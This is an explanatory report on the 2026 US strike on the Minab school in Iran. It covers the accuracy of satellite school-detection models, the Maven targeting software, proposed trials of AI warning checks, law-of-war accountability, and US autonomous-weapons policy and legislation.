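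Public coordinates for schools are often imprecise. Researchers at UNICEF, the UN children's fund, found many African schools listed several hundred metres from their actual locations, and allowed a margin of 250 metres when matching records to buildings. The Minab school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation, so a 250-metre margin would have flagged real naval buildings along with the school. A much narrower margin might have missed the school if its listing was slightly off. An enemy could also list a fake school at a missile depot. For both reasons, a match with a listed school should prompt a review rather than automatically remove the target.

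Software could also link unconnected databases. If an analyst's remark and a target record have the same identification number or nearby coordinates, a program can show them side by side. This does not require AI, although a language model could help by flagging that a remark about play markings contradicts the label "barracks". Linking the records helps only if somebody noticed that the site had changed and wrote it down, as an analyst did for Minab in 2019.

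The last check is to search a recent image for signs of civilian use with a detector trained to find schools instead of tanks. A false alarm from this detector takes up some of an analyst's time but doesn't risk a strike, so developers can set a low threshold to miss fewer schools.

### How well software finds schools from above

The best public evidence on school detectors comes from Giga, a project of UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union to connect every school to the internet by 2030. Many governments know which schools exist but not where they are. Kenya, for example, has coordinates for only about 7,000 of an estimated 33,000 schools.

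In *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity*, Tingzon, Ozturk and Dotu (2024) trained models to find schools in satellite pictures of ten African countries. They started with official school coordinates and public map data, then obtained pictures of squares 300 metres across, with each pixel covering 60 centimetres. For every school they included two other populated places, such as hospitals, churches and offices. They averaged the scores from three kinds of image model and kept a tenth of the pictures for testing. They chose thresholds that would miss fewer schools, even if that meant more false detections, because people can remove a false detection later more easily than they can restore a missed school.

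*Signal from Space* (Elmimouni, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detector trained on American schools would work in Lesotho, then retrained it with 200 local pictures.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tingzon and colleagues, one model per country | 87 to 97 per cent | 92 to 99.7 per cent |
| Elmimouni and colleagues, trained only on US schools | 30 per cent | 47 per cent |
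| Elmimouni and colleagues, after local retraining | 84 per cent | 95 per cent |

In Lesotho, a detector brought in from another country missed more than half of the schools, but a few hundred local pictures were enough to fix most of the problem. In peacetime, an armed force could collect that many pictures of a likely theatre of war.

Tingzon and colleagues' scores probably overstate how well their models would protect a school like the one in Minab. The researchers removed pictures in which they could not tell the school from the buildings around it, and a school in a former barracks may be just as hard to distinguish. They also left out nursery schools and any non-school site within 300 metres of a known school. The models were therefore never tested on telling a school from a military building next door. In some countries they did slightly worse in cities, probably because hospitals,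 mosques and government buildings can resemble schools.

A nationwide run in Senegal gave less clear results. The software predicted 12,352 schools, while the government's cleaned list had 9,033. The predictions matched 6,983 of the listed schools, or 77 per cent, although recall in the earlier Senegal test was 99.7 per cent. Part of the gap comes from a stricter threshold and part from wrong coordinates in the government's list. Someone would have to check the other 5,369 predictions to find out how many are unmapped schools and how many are false alarms.

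*A Multi-tiered Human-in-the-loop Approach for Interactive School Mapping* (Fibaek, Riley and colleagues, 2025) included military sites among its examples of places that are not schools, which makes its test more relevant to targeting. The model classified 83.2 per cent of very sharp images correctly. Free images with 10-metre pixels added almost nothing, because they were too coarse to show what a building was for. In preliminary work, maps of what had influenced a model often highlighted playgrounds instead of school buildings. A model that relies on playgrounds may miss a school whose yard nobody has painted yet. The researchers expect human reviewers to correct many of the errors, but had not measured this. The software also maps schools only as they were at one moment, so an armed force would have to keep rerunning it.

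Even an imperfect detector could save analysts a lot of time. Judging by their test results, Tingzon and colleagues' models wrongly flagged about 1.5 to 7 per cent of non-school pictures. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes five schools with outdated records. A detector with 95 per cent recall and a 7 per cent false-positive rate would probably flag all five or miss one, along with about 70 other sites. At 20 minutes each, analysts could check the flagged sites in about 25 hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole list. Barracks with parade grounds and football pitches would probably cause more false alarms than churches and offices do, but even if the detector flagged 200 sites, analysts would still save most of the time.

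### What changed after Minab

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of a Bloomberg report from September 2026, describes three kinds of change. Central Command strengthened how it reviews and refreshes planned targets before officers authorise a strike, and added more public data to give analysts a clearer picture of civilian activity around targets. Together with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, it also made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian.

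The public data may be the most valuable addition because it comes from outside the military's files. A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg the new functions check for facts that would disqualify a target and for mistakes that human reviewers may have missed. According to the Los Angeles Times, the same person said the functions had already caught "some anomalies".

That is the only reported result. It doesn't include how many targets the software checked, how many of the anomalies were real mistakes, or how many mistakes the software missed. An anomaly could be a school on a target list or a misspelt place name. Central Command also changed its procedures, data and software at about the same time, so if mistakes did fall, it would be unclear which change had worked.

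Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. The restriction is sensible, because software that rewrote records could spread its own mistakes. But if an analyst drops a target after a warning and nobody corrects the record, the false entry remains for the next person who builds a target list.

Some defence officials and experts privately think the chance of another Minab is still high, according to 72news.ru, which cites a Russian news agency's account of the Bloomberg report. They have reason to worry, because according to Aydogan, commanders reportedly set aside the earlier alerts about old intelligence. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not remove targets and that commanders decide. A commander in a hurry could therefore override a better warning just as easily.

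### How a safety check could backfire

A check for inconsistencies will find none if the photograph, description and label in a target folder are all equally out of date. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the main concern should include how AI amplifies and institutionalises existing failures, not only whether it adds isolated mistakes of its own. A clean result would do this by making an old error look newly verified.

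People may also become less careful when the software finds no problems. Before Minab, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, although it had no such function. Now that it does, the expectation is more reasonable, so staff may rely on it more. Suppose a target list contains 20 mistakes and reviewers working alone catch half, leaving 10. If software first catches 40 per cent and the reviewers still catch half of the rest, 6 get through. If the reviewers stop checking because the software has cleared the list, 12 get through, two more than with reviewers alone.

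Recognition software can find people to attack as well as people to protect. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published with The Intercept, describes the 2019 US raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor told NPR that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody established who was inside it. In that case, the attack on civilians resulted from the same ability that let Maven spot a shepherd faster than an analyst could.

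Shabibi also examined Maven's early years in Somalia, where US forces introduced it in December 2017. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This undermines any claim that the benefit is already established. It doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes and the rules for them may have changed in the same period.

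Greater accuracy could come with more deaths. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but he adds that automation makes more strikes possible. If AI cut the share of wrong targets from 2 to 1 per cent but allowed a force to strike 3,000 sites instead of 1,000, wrong targets would rise from 20 to 30.

### Asking for the tools, then testing them

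Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who said that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, also told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up this kind of error. He thinks it matters less whether a human or a machine gives the answer than whether anyone checks it afterwards.

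Palantir changed Maven within about seven months of the strike, which fits Lewis's complaint about missing features. But commanders reportedly ignored alerts, which shows that asking for a tool is not enough. Checking afterwards would also show whether the warnings are any good.

A convincing trial would have two parts. In the first, testers would plant outdated records in realistic target lists. They could use sites in friendly countries where they know a barracks has become a school or clinic. They would give all analysts the old file and the usual tools, then randomly assign them to three groups. The first would follow the old procedure, the second would also get recent images and public data but no AI, and the third would get the same material as the second plus the AI check. Without the second group, testers could not tell whether an improvement came from AI or from newer information.

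Researchers testing the warning software would count the civilian sites that each group of analysts approved, the real military sites it rejected and the hours it spent. They should also include in the test false records that the software wrongly clears, to see whether analysts still catch them. Officers with the authority to override warnings should take part under a realistic deadline, because the software can't prevent a mistaken strike if they ignore it.

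The trial would need about 200 planted records per group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the share of mistakes missed from 20 to 10 per cent. If planted records made up 2 per cent of the list, so that analysts did not come to expect them, each group would have to review 10,000 records. At 20 minutes per record, the three groups together would need about 10,000 hours, or about a month's work for 60 analysts. A higher share of planted records would reduce the work but make the trial less realistic.

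The second part would take place in real operations, where investigators would check a random sample of strikes against their target records. They would need a log of which strikes used which software. Shabibi writes that the number of early strikes Maven assisted remains classified. In February 2024 a Central Command official said that Maven had helped identify targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria, which Airwars calls the first such public statement about individual strikes. The AI check would have a net benefit if it lowered both the share and the total number of wrong targets, and not merely because the force rejected many genuine military sites.

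## What does the law require before a strike, and who answers for a mistake?

The law of war requires an armed force to check its targets, but the force can choose whether to use AI to do so. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the Protocol. It did ratify the 1949 Conventions, but they contain few rules on choosing targets. American planners are therefore bound mainly by customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation and that apply without a treaty.

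### The rules on choosing a target

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives. Article 52 of the Protocol defines these as objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Past military use alone therefore doesn't make a building a military objective. A naval building that had become a school by 2016 was a civilian object in 2026, regardless of its label in the target record.

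Under the same article, attackers who doubt whether the enemy is using a school, a home or a place of worship for military action must presume that it is not.

The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Under Article 57, attackers must also take constant care to spare civilians, and anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian.

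| Rule | US position |
|---|---|
| Distinction | Accepts it as custom, but holds that a reasonable mistake made in good faith does not breach it |
| Presumption of civilian use | Recognises a duty to presume, which "available information" can displace |
| Proportionality | Accepts it as custom |
| Precautions, including verification | Accepts them as custom, but judges attackers by the information they had |

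The US position has moved most on the presumption of protection. Earlier editions of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained such a presumption. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) points out that the 2023 update recognises a legal duty to presume protection. But in Minab, the file listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Under the American wording, that entry could count as available information and displace the presumption, even though it was wrong. The Protocol's wording might not have helped either, because a planner who trusted the file would not have doubted that the building was a military target.

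States also disagree about how much information attackers must collect. The American manual tells them to judge in good faith from the information they have. According to Kumar, Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the Netherlands think an attack requires accurate intelligence about protected places and about how civilians live around the target. Under their reading, neglecting the database would be part of the violation. Under the American reading, it is easier to leave out anything that happened before a planner opened the file.

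### What "feasible" means when a web search would have shown the school

A treaty on incendiary weapons that the United States has joined defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances, including military ones. The test is what attackers could have done before the strike, so a check is not legally required just because it would, in hindsight, have caught the mistake.

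What is feasible depends on time, danger and access. A headquarters planning to hit a walled compound can do far more than a crew under fire. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that it is hard to call relying on years-old data "everything feasible" when the site was fixed, the United States could observe it freely and unclassified images showed the change. The United States also chose the date of the attack. Spending 20 minutes checking each of the 1,000 first-day targets would have taken about 42 analysts one working day.

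The best counterargument is that individuals rely on information they are given. Just Security's *In Response to the Letter by International Law Experts*, a reply by former senior law-of-war advisers to the US Army, quotes the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol. The commentary accepts this of people who plan a long-range attack, who "cannot be expected to have personal knowledge" of the target. This is a good defence for the sailors who launched the missiles, and perhaps for an officer who received the list the night before, but a poor one for the organisation that supplied the information.

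Which precautions are feasible also depends on rank. Kumar cites commentators who note that a measure beyond a junior commander's authority may be easy for a senior one, so the duty to gather information can reach the highest levels. A targeting officer could not postpone the war, but could search for the site's name. Lack of time is a weak excuse when commanders create the shortage themselves, and the people who demanded an overwhelming first day could have accepted a shorter target list.

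### Applying the rules to Minab

The school was a civilian object, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* concludes from the initial investigations that the strike targeted it directly. Lawyers disagree on whether that is enough to make the strike unlawful. The March analysis in Just Security calls such an attack a violation of distinction on its face, because the target must actually be military, but acknowledges the US exception for reasonable mistakes. The former Army advisers hold that a mistake breaks the law only if it was unreasonable, and wrote in April that nobody yet knew enough to call this one unreasonable.

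The proportionality rule adds little protection against this kind of mistake. A planner who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility would have expected few civilian deaths, and could have judged the strike proportionate in good faith while relying on false information.

The duty to verify is the strongest ground for finding a violation, because failing to verify a target is itself a breach, whatever the planner believed. The case has become stronger since April, because inquiry officials cited in the Los Angeles Times have said there was clear evidence that the site's purpose had changed. The school may not have been the only protected place that planners missed. Kumar reports at least seven impact sites in the adjoining compound, including one on the roof of a medical clinic.

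Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Just Security reports that the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first impact, and that the second missile hit that room. If someone was watching between impacts, the duty to stop applied to the later missiles. If those missiles were already on their way and nobody was watching, the failure was in the planning.

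### The UN mission's finding

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, created in 2022 and chaired by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain, published its findings on the strike on 17 September 2026. It used the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that investigators interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos. The interviews were for the whole report, which also covers Iran's killing of protesters, so some of the 73 may not have spoken about Minab.

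Investigators concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and found no evidence of military use, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They listed features that were publicly visible before the strike, such as murals, a school sign and playgrounds, and cited reports that satellite images of the site showed people.

The mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, a failure that "went beyond mere negligence". In its view, US forces directed the strike while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It classified the strike as the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report* on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes its conclusion that the United States "acted wilfully", in the sense of recklessly. The Indian Express'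 *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran* quotes a passage in which the mission linked the "deprioritisation" of civilian harm mitigation to public statements by the president and the defense secretary.

US officials rejected the report without answering its findings on verification. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside body's work. A White House spokeswoman said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In June, before the report, President Trump said that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission's finding of recklessness doesn't depend on anyone having meant to attack the school.

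Some criticism of the mission's war-crimes analysis came from lawyers who do not defend the war. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) calls the analysis unconvincing, even though it describes the US attack on Iran as an act of aggression and says American forces undoubtedly committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, similarly writes that the mission could have said more to make its case.

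The mission's argument for a war crime is weakest where it moves from carelessness to awareness. A careful analyst would have found the murals and the school sign, but they don't show that anyone in the chain of command suspected the site was a school. The mission also attributed awareness to "the US", while a criminal court would need to identify a person who was aware. Investigators had little chance to do that because the United States did not respond to their requests for information. The finding that the United States failed to verify the target therefore rests on firmer evidence than the finding of a war crime.

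### Can a mistake be a war crime?

A war crime needs both a serious violation and a guilty state of mind. The dispute is over which states of mind qualify.

| State of mind | What it would mean in Minab | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone knew it was a school and ordered the strike | Yes |
| Recklessness | Someone knew of a substantial risk that it was civilian and went ahead | Disputed |
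| Negligence | Someone should have seen the risk but did not | Usually no |
| Reasonable mistake | Staff made proper checks and were still wrong | No |

The case for including recklessness comes mainly from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in the Galić case in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The Red Cross takes the same view in its study of customary law. More than 100 US-based experts relied on this standard in a letter of 2 April, writing that the Minab strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

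These precedents are less helpful than they look. Galić commanded the forces that shelled and sniped at Sarajevo for nearly two years, which is very different from one attack based on a false record. The US military also uses "willfully" to mean deliberately. After the Kunduz hospital strike, it said the term "war crimes" is "typically reserved for intentional acts". The March analysis in Just Security reaches a similar result under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, which generally requires intent and knowledge. An expert interviewed in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *What International Law Experts are Watching in Iran* takes the broadest view and includes gross negligence, but few of the other analyses support that.

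The former Army advisers also objected to the experts' letter on the facts. They wrote that recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that nothing showed anyone knew the intelligence might be wrong. But they accepted that a case for recklessness "might be viable" if someone had ignored alerts about the intelligence. Three months later, CNN's sources said that commanders had ignored such alerts for some targets. If investigators confirm that one of those alerts was on the Minab record, the facts would come much closer to meeting the advisers' test for recklessness.

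Even then, a prosecutor would have to show that the risk was substantial. An alert that a file is old does not mean the building is a school. Suppose a commander approves 200 flagged sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of being civilian. The chance that at least one is civilian is about 87 per cent. Criminal charges usually concern a particular attack, so the commander could make a mistaken strike very likely without taking an obviously large risk at any one site. Tools that help staff approve more targets in a day make this problem worse.

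### Who could answer for it

The commander who approved the strike is the most obvious person to hold responsible, because the duty to verify applies to whoever decides. Commanders can also answer for crimes by their subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known of those crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But command responsibility requires a crime by somebody else, so it does not apply if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake.

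An analyst who left the record unchanged probably committed no war crime, but may have neglected a duty. The March analysis in Just Security calls dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, the most realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that the person intended to hit a school. However, the charge applies only to service members, while many intelligence analysts are civilians, and it could punish a junior employee for a backlog that senior officials had tolerated for years.

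Other charges are hard to apply. The military code lists no war crimes, so prosecutors use ordinary offences such as murder. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer quoted by Kumar, says that applying these to targeting decisions is like forcing a square peg into a round hole. The former Army advisers doubt that the federal War Crimes Act covers a reckless attack.

The reviewing lawyer advises but does not decide. A lawyer who reads that a building is a Guard facility will correctly advise that a Guard facility is a lawful target. For that reason, the March analysis treats the legal review as evidence of a failure in the system. The lawyer would bear more of the blame if the file showed how old its images were and the lawyer did not ask about their age.

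The state is in principle the easiest party to hold responsible, because it answers for what its forces do even if no particular officer is proven guilty. It must investigate credible allegations of serious violations and make full reparation for unlawful harm. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) sets out what a proper inquiry should establish using all the evidence, whatever its classification, including the exact munition, its fuse setting and the mission records. The US inquiry may have done this, but outsiders cannot tell while the report is secret.

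In practice, the state's responsibility is hard to enforce. The United States has often made payments to victims without admitting fault, and Kumar writes that such payments are not intended to meet international standards of reparation. In November an Iranian vice-president said that Tehran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that relays Iranian state television. The report names no court. Judges generally treat foreign states as immune from suits over their armed forces' conduct, so the European cases have poor prospects. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on Iranian territory, but that could also expose Iranian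 officials to prosecution.

The supplier is the party best protected from liability. Crootof writes that military contractors are indemnified against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. Palantir says it was never responsible for the quality of the data. Anyone bringing a claim against the company would have to show that it promised a check for old intelligence or misled users about one, and no public evidence shows either.

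### Does AI open a responsibility gap?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument for a gap in responsibility. If an autonomous weapon chooses a target that nobody intended or could have predicted, it seems unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and punishing the machine makes no sense. So there may be nobody we can justly hold responsible.

With decision-support software, a person always approves the strike, so someone can always be named. There would still be an accountability gap, because the analyst relied on the database, the targeting officer on Maven, and the commander on both of them, and each can honestly say that the reliance seemed reasonable. Just Security's March analysis suggests that a system like Maven may have "laundered" an old classification by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. Crootof warns of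 "moral offloading", in which handing a hard decision to a machine quiets an operator's doubts.

The usual reply to concerns about AI in targeting is that existing law already covers its use. People must verify targets and cannot pass that duty to an algorithm. Others can judge a commander's decision to rely on an untested tool, and the state remains responsible whichever tool its forces use.

This reply is convincing on state responsibility but less so on criminal liability. Recklessness depends on what a person knew, and software can reduce what people know. If an alert about old intelligence disappeared when the Minab record moved into Maven, later reviewers would have a better defence than if they had read the paper file. But software can also make responsibility easier to trace. A log of who saw which warning, and when, is better evidence than officers' memories, provided investigators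 can see it.

Minab also shows that a gap can exist without much AI. The Belgrade embassy bombing involved the same kind of gap, because reviewers assumed that someone else had checked the location. AI makes this old problem worse because people also assume that the AI has checked.

### Crootof's case against blaming AI

Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks the debate about AI distracts from the institution that used it. She argues that the Pentagon had a deeply flawed process for choosing targets and had abandoned the methods it developed to reduce such mistakes. Officials called the Kunduz strike a "tragic incident" and the Kabul strike a "tragic mistake". Blaming the software would be another way to present a predictable failure as an accident.

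The evidence from Minab mostly supports her. Officials were responsible for the false record, the rushed order and the unused civilian-harm team. But in the first weeks they did not blame AI. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a German-based blog on international law, the internal inquiry denied that the technology had caused the misidentification. Officials attributed it to human error. Blaming human error can protect an institution just as well as blaming AI, because it directs attention to an analyst and away from the people who set the deadline and cut the staff.

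Crootof also identifies a legal loophole. People are not criminally liable unless they acted wilfully, and the state owes nothing unless it committed a wrongful act. Crootof considers both standards appropriate but says that together they leave the victims of accidents without a remedy, and proposes ways to compensate them.

The loophole is narrower than this suggests, because failing to make a feasible check is itself a wrongful act, even without intent. It probably does not cover Minab. But while the files are secret, bereaved parents cannot prove which checks staff skipped. A compensation scheme that did not require proof of fault would pay them sooner and give the Pentagon a financial reason to count its mistakes. However, a rich state could treat the payments as a routine cost of war.

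### Do weapons reviews reach decision-support software?

Article 36 of the Protocol is meant to catch problems earlier. It requires each party to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break the law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but reviews its weapons under its own policy. States carry out these reviews themselves and do not have to publish them.

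An autonomous drone clearly needs a review, but it is less clear whether Maven does. Software that only displays reports on a map is not a weapon. But software that ranks targets and proposes a missile for each one affects whom a force attacks, so there is a good argument that using it is a "method of warfare". The Protocol does not define the term, and US policy refers mainly to weapons and weapon systems, so a military that doesn't want to review such software can probably avoid it.

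A conventional review might not have helped in Minab. Reviewers consider whether a system can be used lawfully in its normal role, as both Maven and the Tomahawk can, and do not check individual target files. A useful review of decision-support software would have to cover the software's error rate in the field and what its users believe it checks. Reviewers would also have to repeat it after major updates, which would be difficult under the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models.

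## What limits do US law, policy and companies put on AI in lethal decisions?

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. In 2026 the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it, a Senate committee voted to turn parts of it into law, and the AI company Anthropic fought the Pentagon over the company's own limits. All these efforts focus on weapons that attack without a person's approval. People approved the strike in Minab, so few of the rules address the mistake that led to it.

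### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of a Department of Defense directive first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A drone that follows a car its pilot has marked is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to attack any army lorry it finds along a road is autonomous, even if someone is watching and can stop it.

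US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each strike. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the 2023 revision kept the phrase unchanged and that the phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the recognition of human judgment but called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up old ambiguities.

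Some flexibility is reasonable, because a ship's crew under attack from a dozen missiles cannot deliberate over each interception the way a planner can study a building days before a strike. But the phrase does not specify how much study by the planner is enough.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions and that lawyers have reviewed it. If the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, it needs a new review.

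Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, even though Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption reflects how little time defenders have to respond and does not depend on how often a system has been wrong.

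The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the testing and legal review that other parts of the directive require. The Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive more of the directive, because it can waive requirements not set by statute and the directive is not a statute.

### Why Maven falls outside the main rules

The directive excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven does not carry a warhead or steer missiles, so on an ordinary reading the directive does not apply to it.

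Maven and the missiles it helps to assign could arguably be treated as a single weapon system, but that system would be semi-autonomous because an officer approves each target. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers software that points out potential targets to operators or ranks the ones they have selected, as long as operators control the final selection. The combined system would still need testing and a legal review, but not a senior official's approval.

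One of the remaining requirements could have helped in Minab: a weapon's screens and controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions the system will perform and which the operators must perform. A clear notice that users had to check the age of the intelligence themselves might have corrected the false belief at Central Command that inquiry officials described, but it would not have forced anyone to look at a new photograph.

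The directive's purpose is to minimise "unintended engagements", in which a weapon attacks people or objects that its commanders did not intend to target. The Minab strike was a different kind of failure, because the missiles hit the building that commanders meant to hit.

The directive requires rigorous testing of AI inside weapons but does not cover AI used at headquarters, which can influence many more strikes than a single weapon does. Press accounts sometimes exaggerate this gap. For example, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

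Maven is still subject to the law of war, targeting doctrine and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The principles date from 2020 and call for relevant staff to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology". If the inquiry officials are right, some Maven users lacked that understanding. The principle doesn't set a test or designate someone who must stop a strike if staff fail it.

### The overdue rewrite

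On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews of the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version had appeared publicly by early December.

The memorandum could support either looser or tighter rules. It orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told clients that the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon should keep its basic definitions but update them, because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Clearer definitions would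 help officials decide which drones need a senior review. The directive would still not cover Maven unless the Pentagon also extended it to software that is not a weapon.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has already moved towards more autonomy. In April, the military approved a revision without announcing it, which Bloomberg later reviewed. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, NDTV's copy of the Bloomberg story, reports that the doctrine says a person initiates actions in today's systems and envisions future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them.

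A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may be true of current practice, but it is a weak guarantee, because the directive does not require a human in the loop and the new doctrine describes an expected shift away from having one. The doctrine also has new material on civilian harm mitigation, which is more relevant to what went wrong in Minab, but the Pentagon has not released the document, so outsiders cannot tell whether it makes any check compulsory.

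### What Congress might require

Congress sets much of US defence policy through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law. The act for fiscal 2026 already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to the research group LawAI. The standard could cover models in Maven as well as in drones. But testing a model will not reveal that one record among thousands lists a school as a military facility.

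In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved much more detailed rules in its draft for fiscal 2027. The table lists the main provisions of the Senate and House versions.

| Provision | What it would do | Would it have required a check of the Minab record? |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment (Senate) | Make the Pentagon "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" | No, because officers approved the target |
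| Human responsibility (Senate) | Require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | No, for the same reason |
| Supervision and shutdown (Senate) | Require ways for people to monitor a system, intervene and take manual control | No, because nothing malfunctioned |
| Records (Senate) | Require systems to keep their target-selection data and logic | No, but investigators could trace the mistake afterwards |
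| Incident repository (Senate) | Collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | No |
| Policy update (House) | Make the Pentagon update its policy on AI and autonomous weapons | Only if the new policy covered target records |
| Minab report (House) | Give the Pentagon 30 days after the final report to send it to a House committee | No |

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate committee's text mostly follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also uses large parts of Senator Mark Kelly's stand-alone bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). According to Quiver Quantitative's summary of Kelly's bill, also titled *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), "ultimate human responsibility"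 means that a human operator can understand and supervise an autonomous weapon and intervene in its operation.

This definition would give operators a larger role than pressing a button, but it concerns whether they understand the weapon, and the officers in Minab needed to understand the target. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's provision would effectively override Trump's memorandum by preventing the Pentagon from removing people from the kill chain. That is probably too strong, because a person who can supervise and intervene may still be only "on the loop", watching a weapon that attacks by itself.

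The Senate text forbids using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This is narrower than the ban on killer robots that some coverage describes, because an autonomous weapon that meets the standard would remain legal. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee largely endorsed such weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The only categorical prohibition on a weapon decision covers launching or detonating a nuclear weapon. A proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting did not make it into the text.

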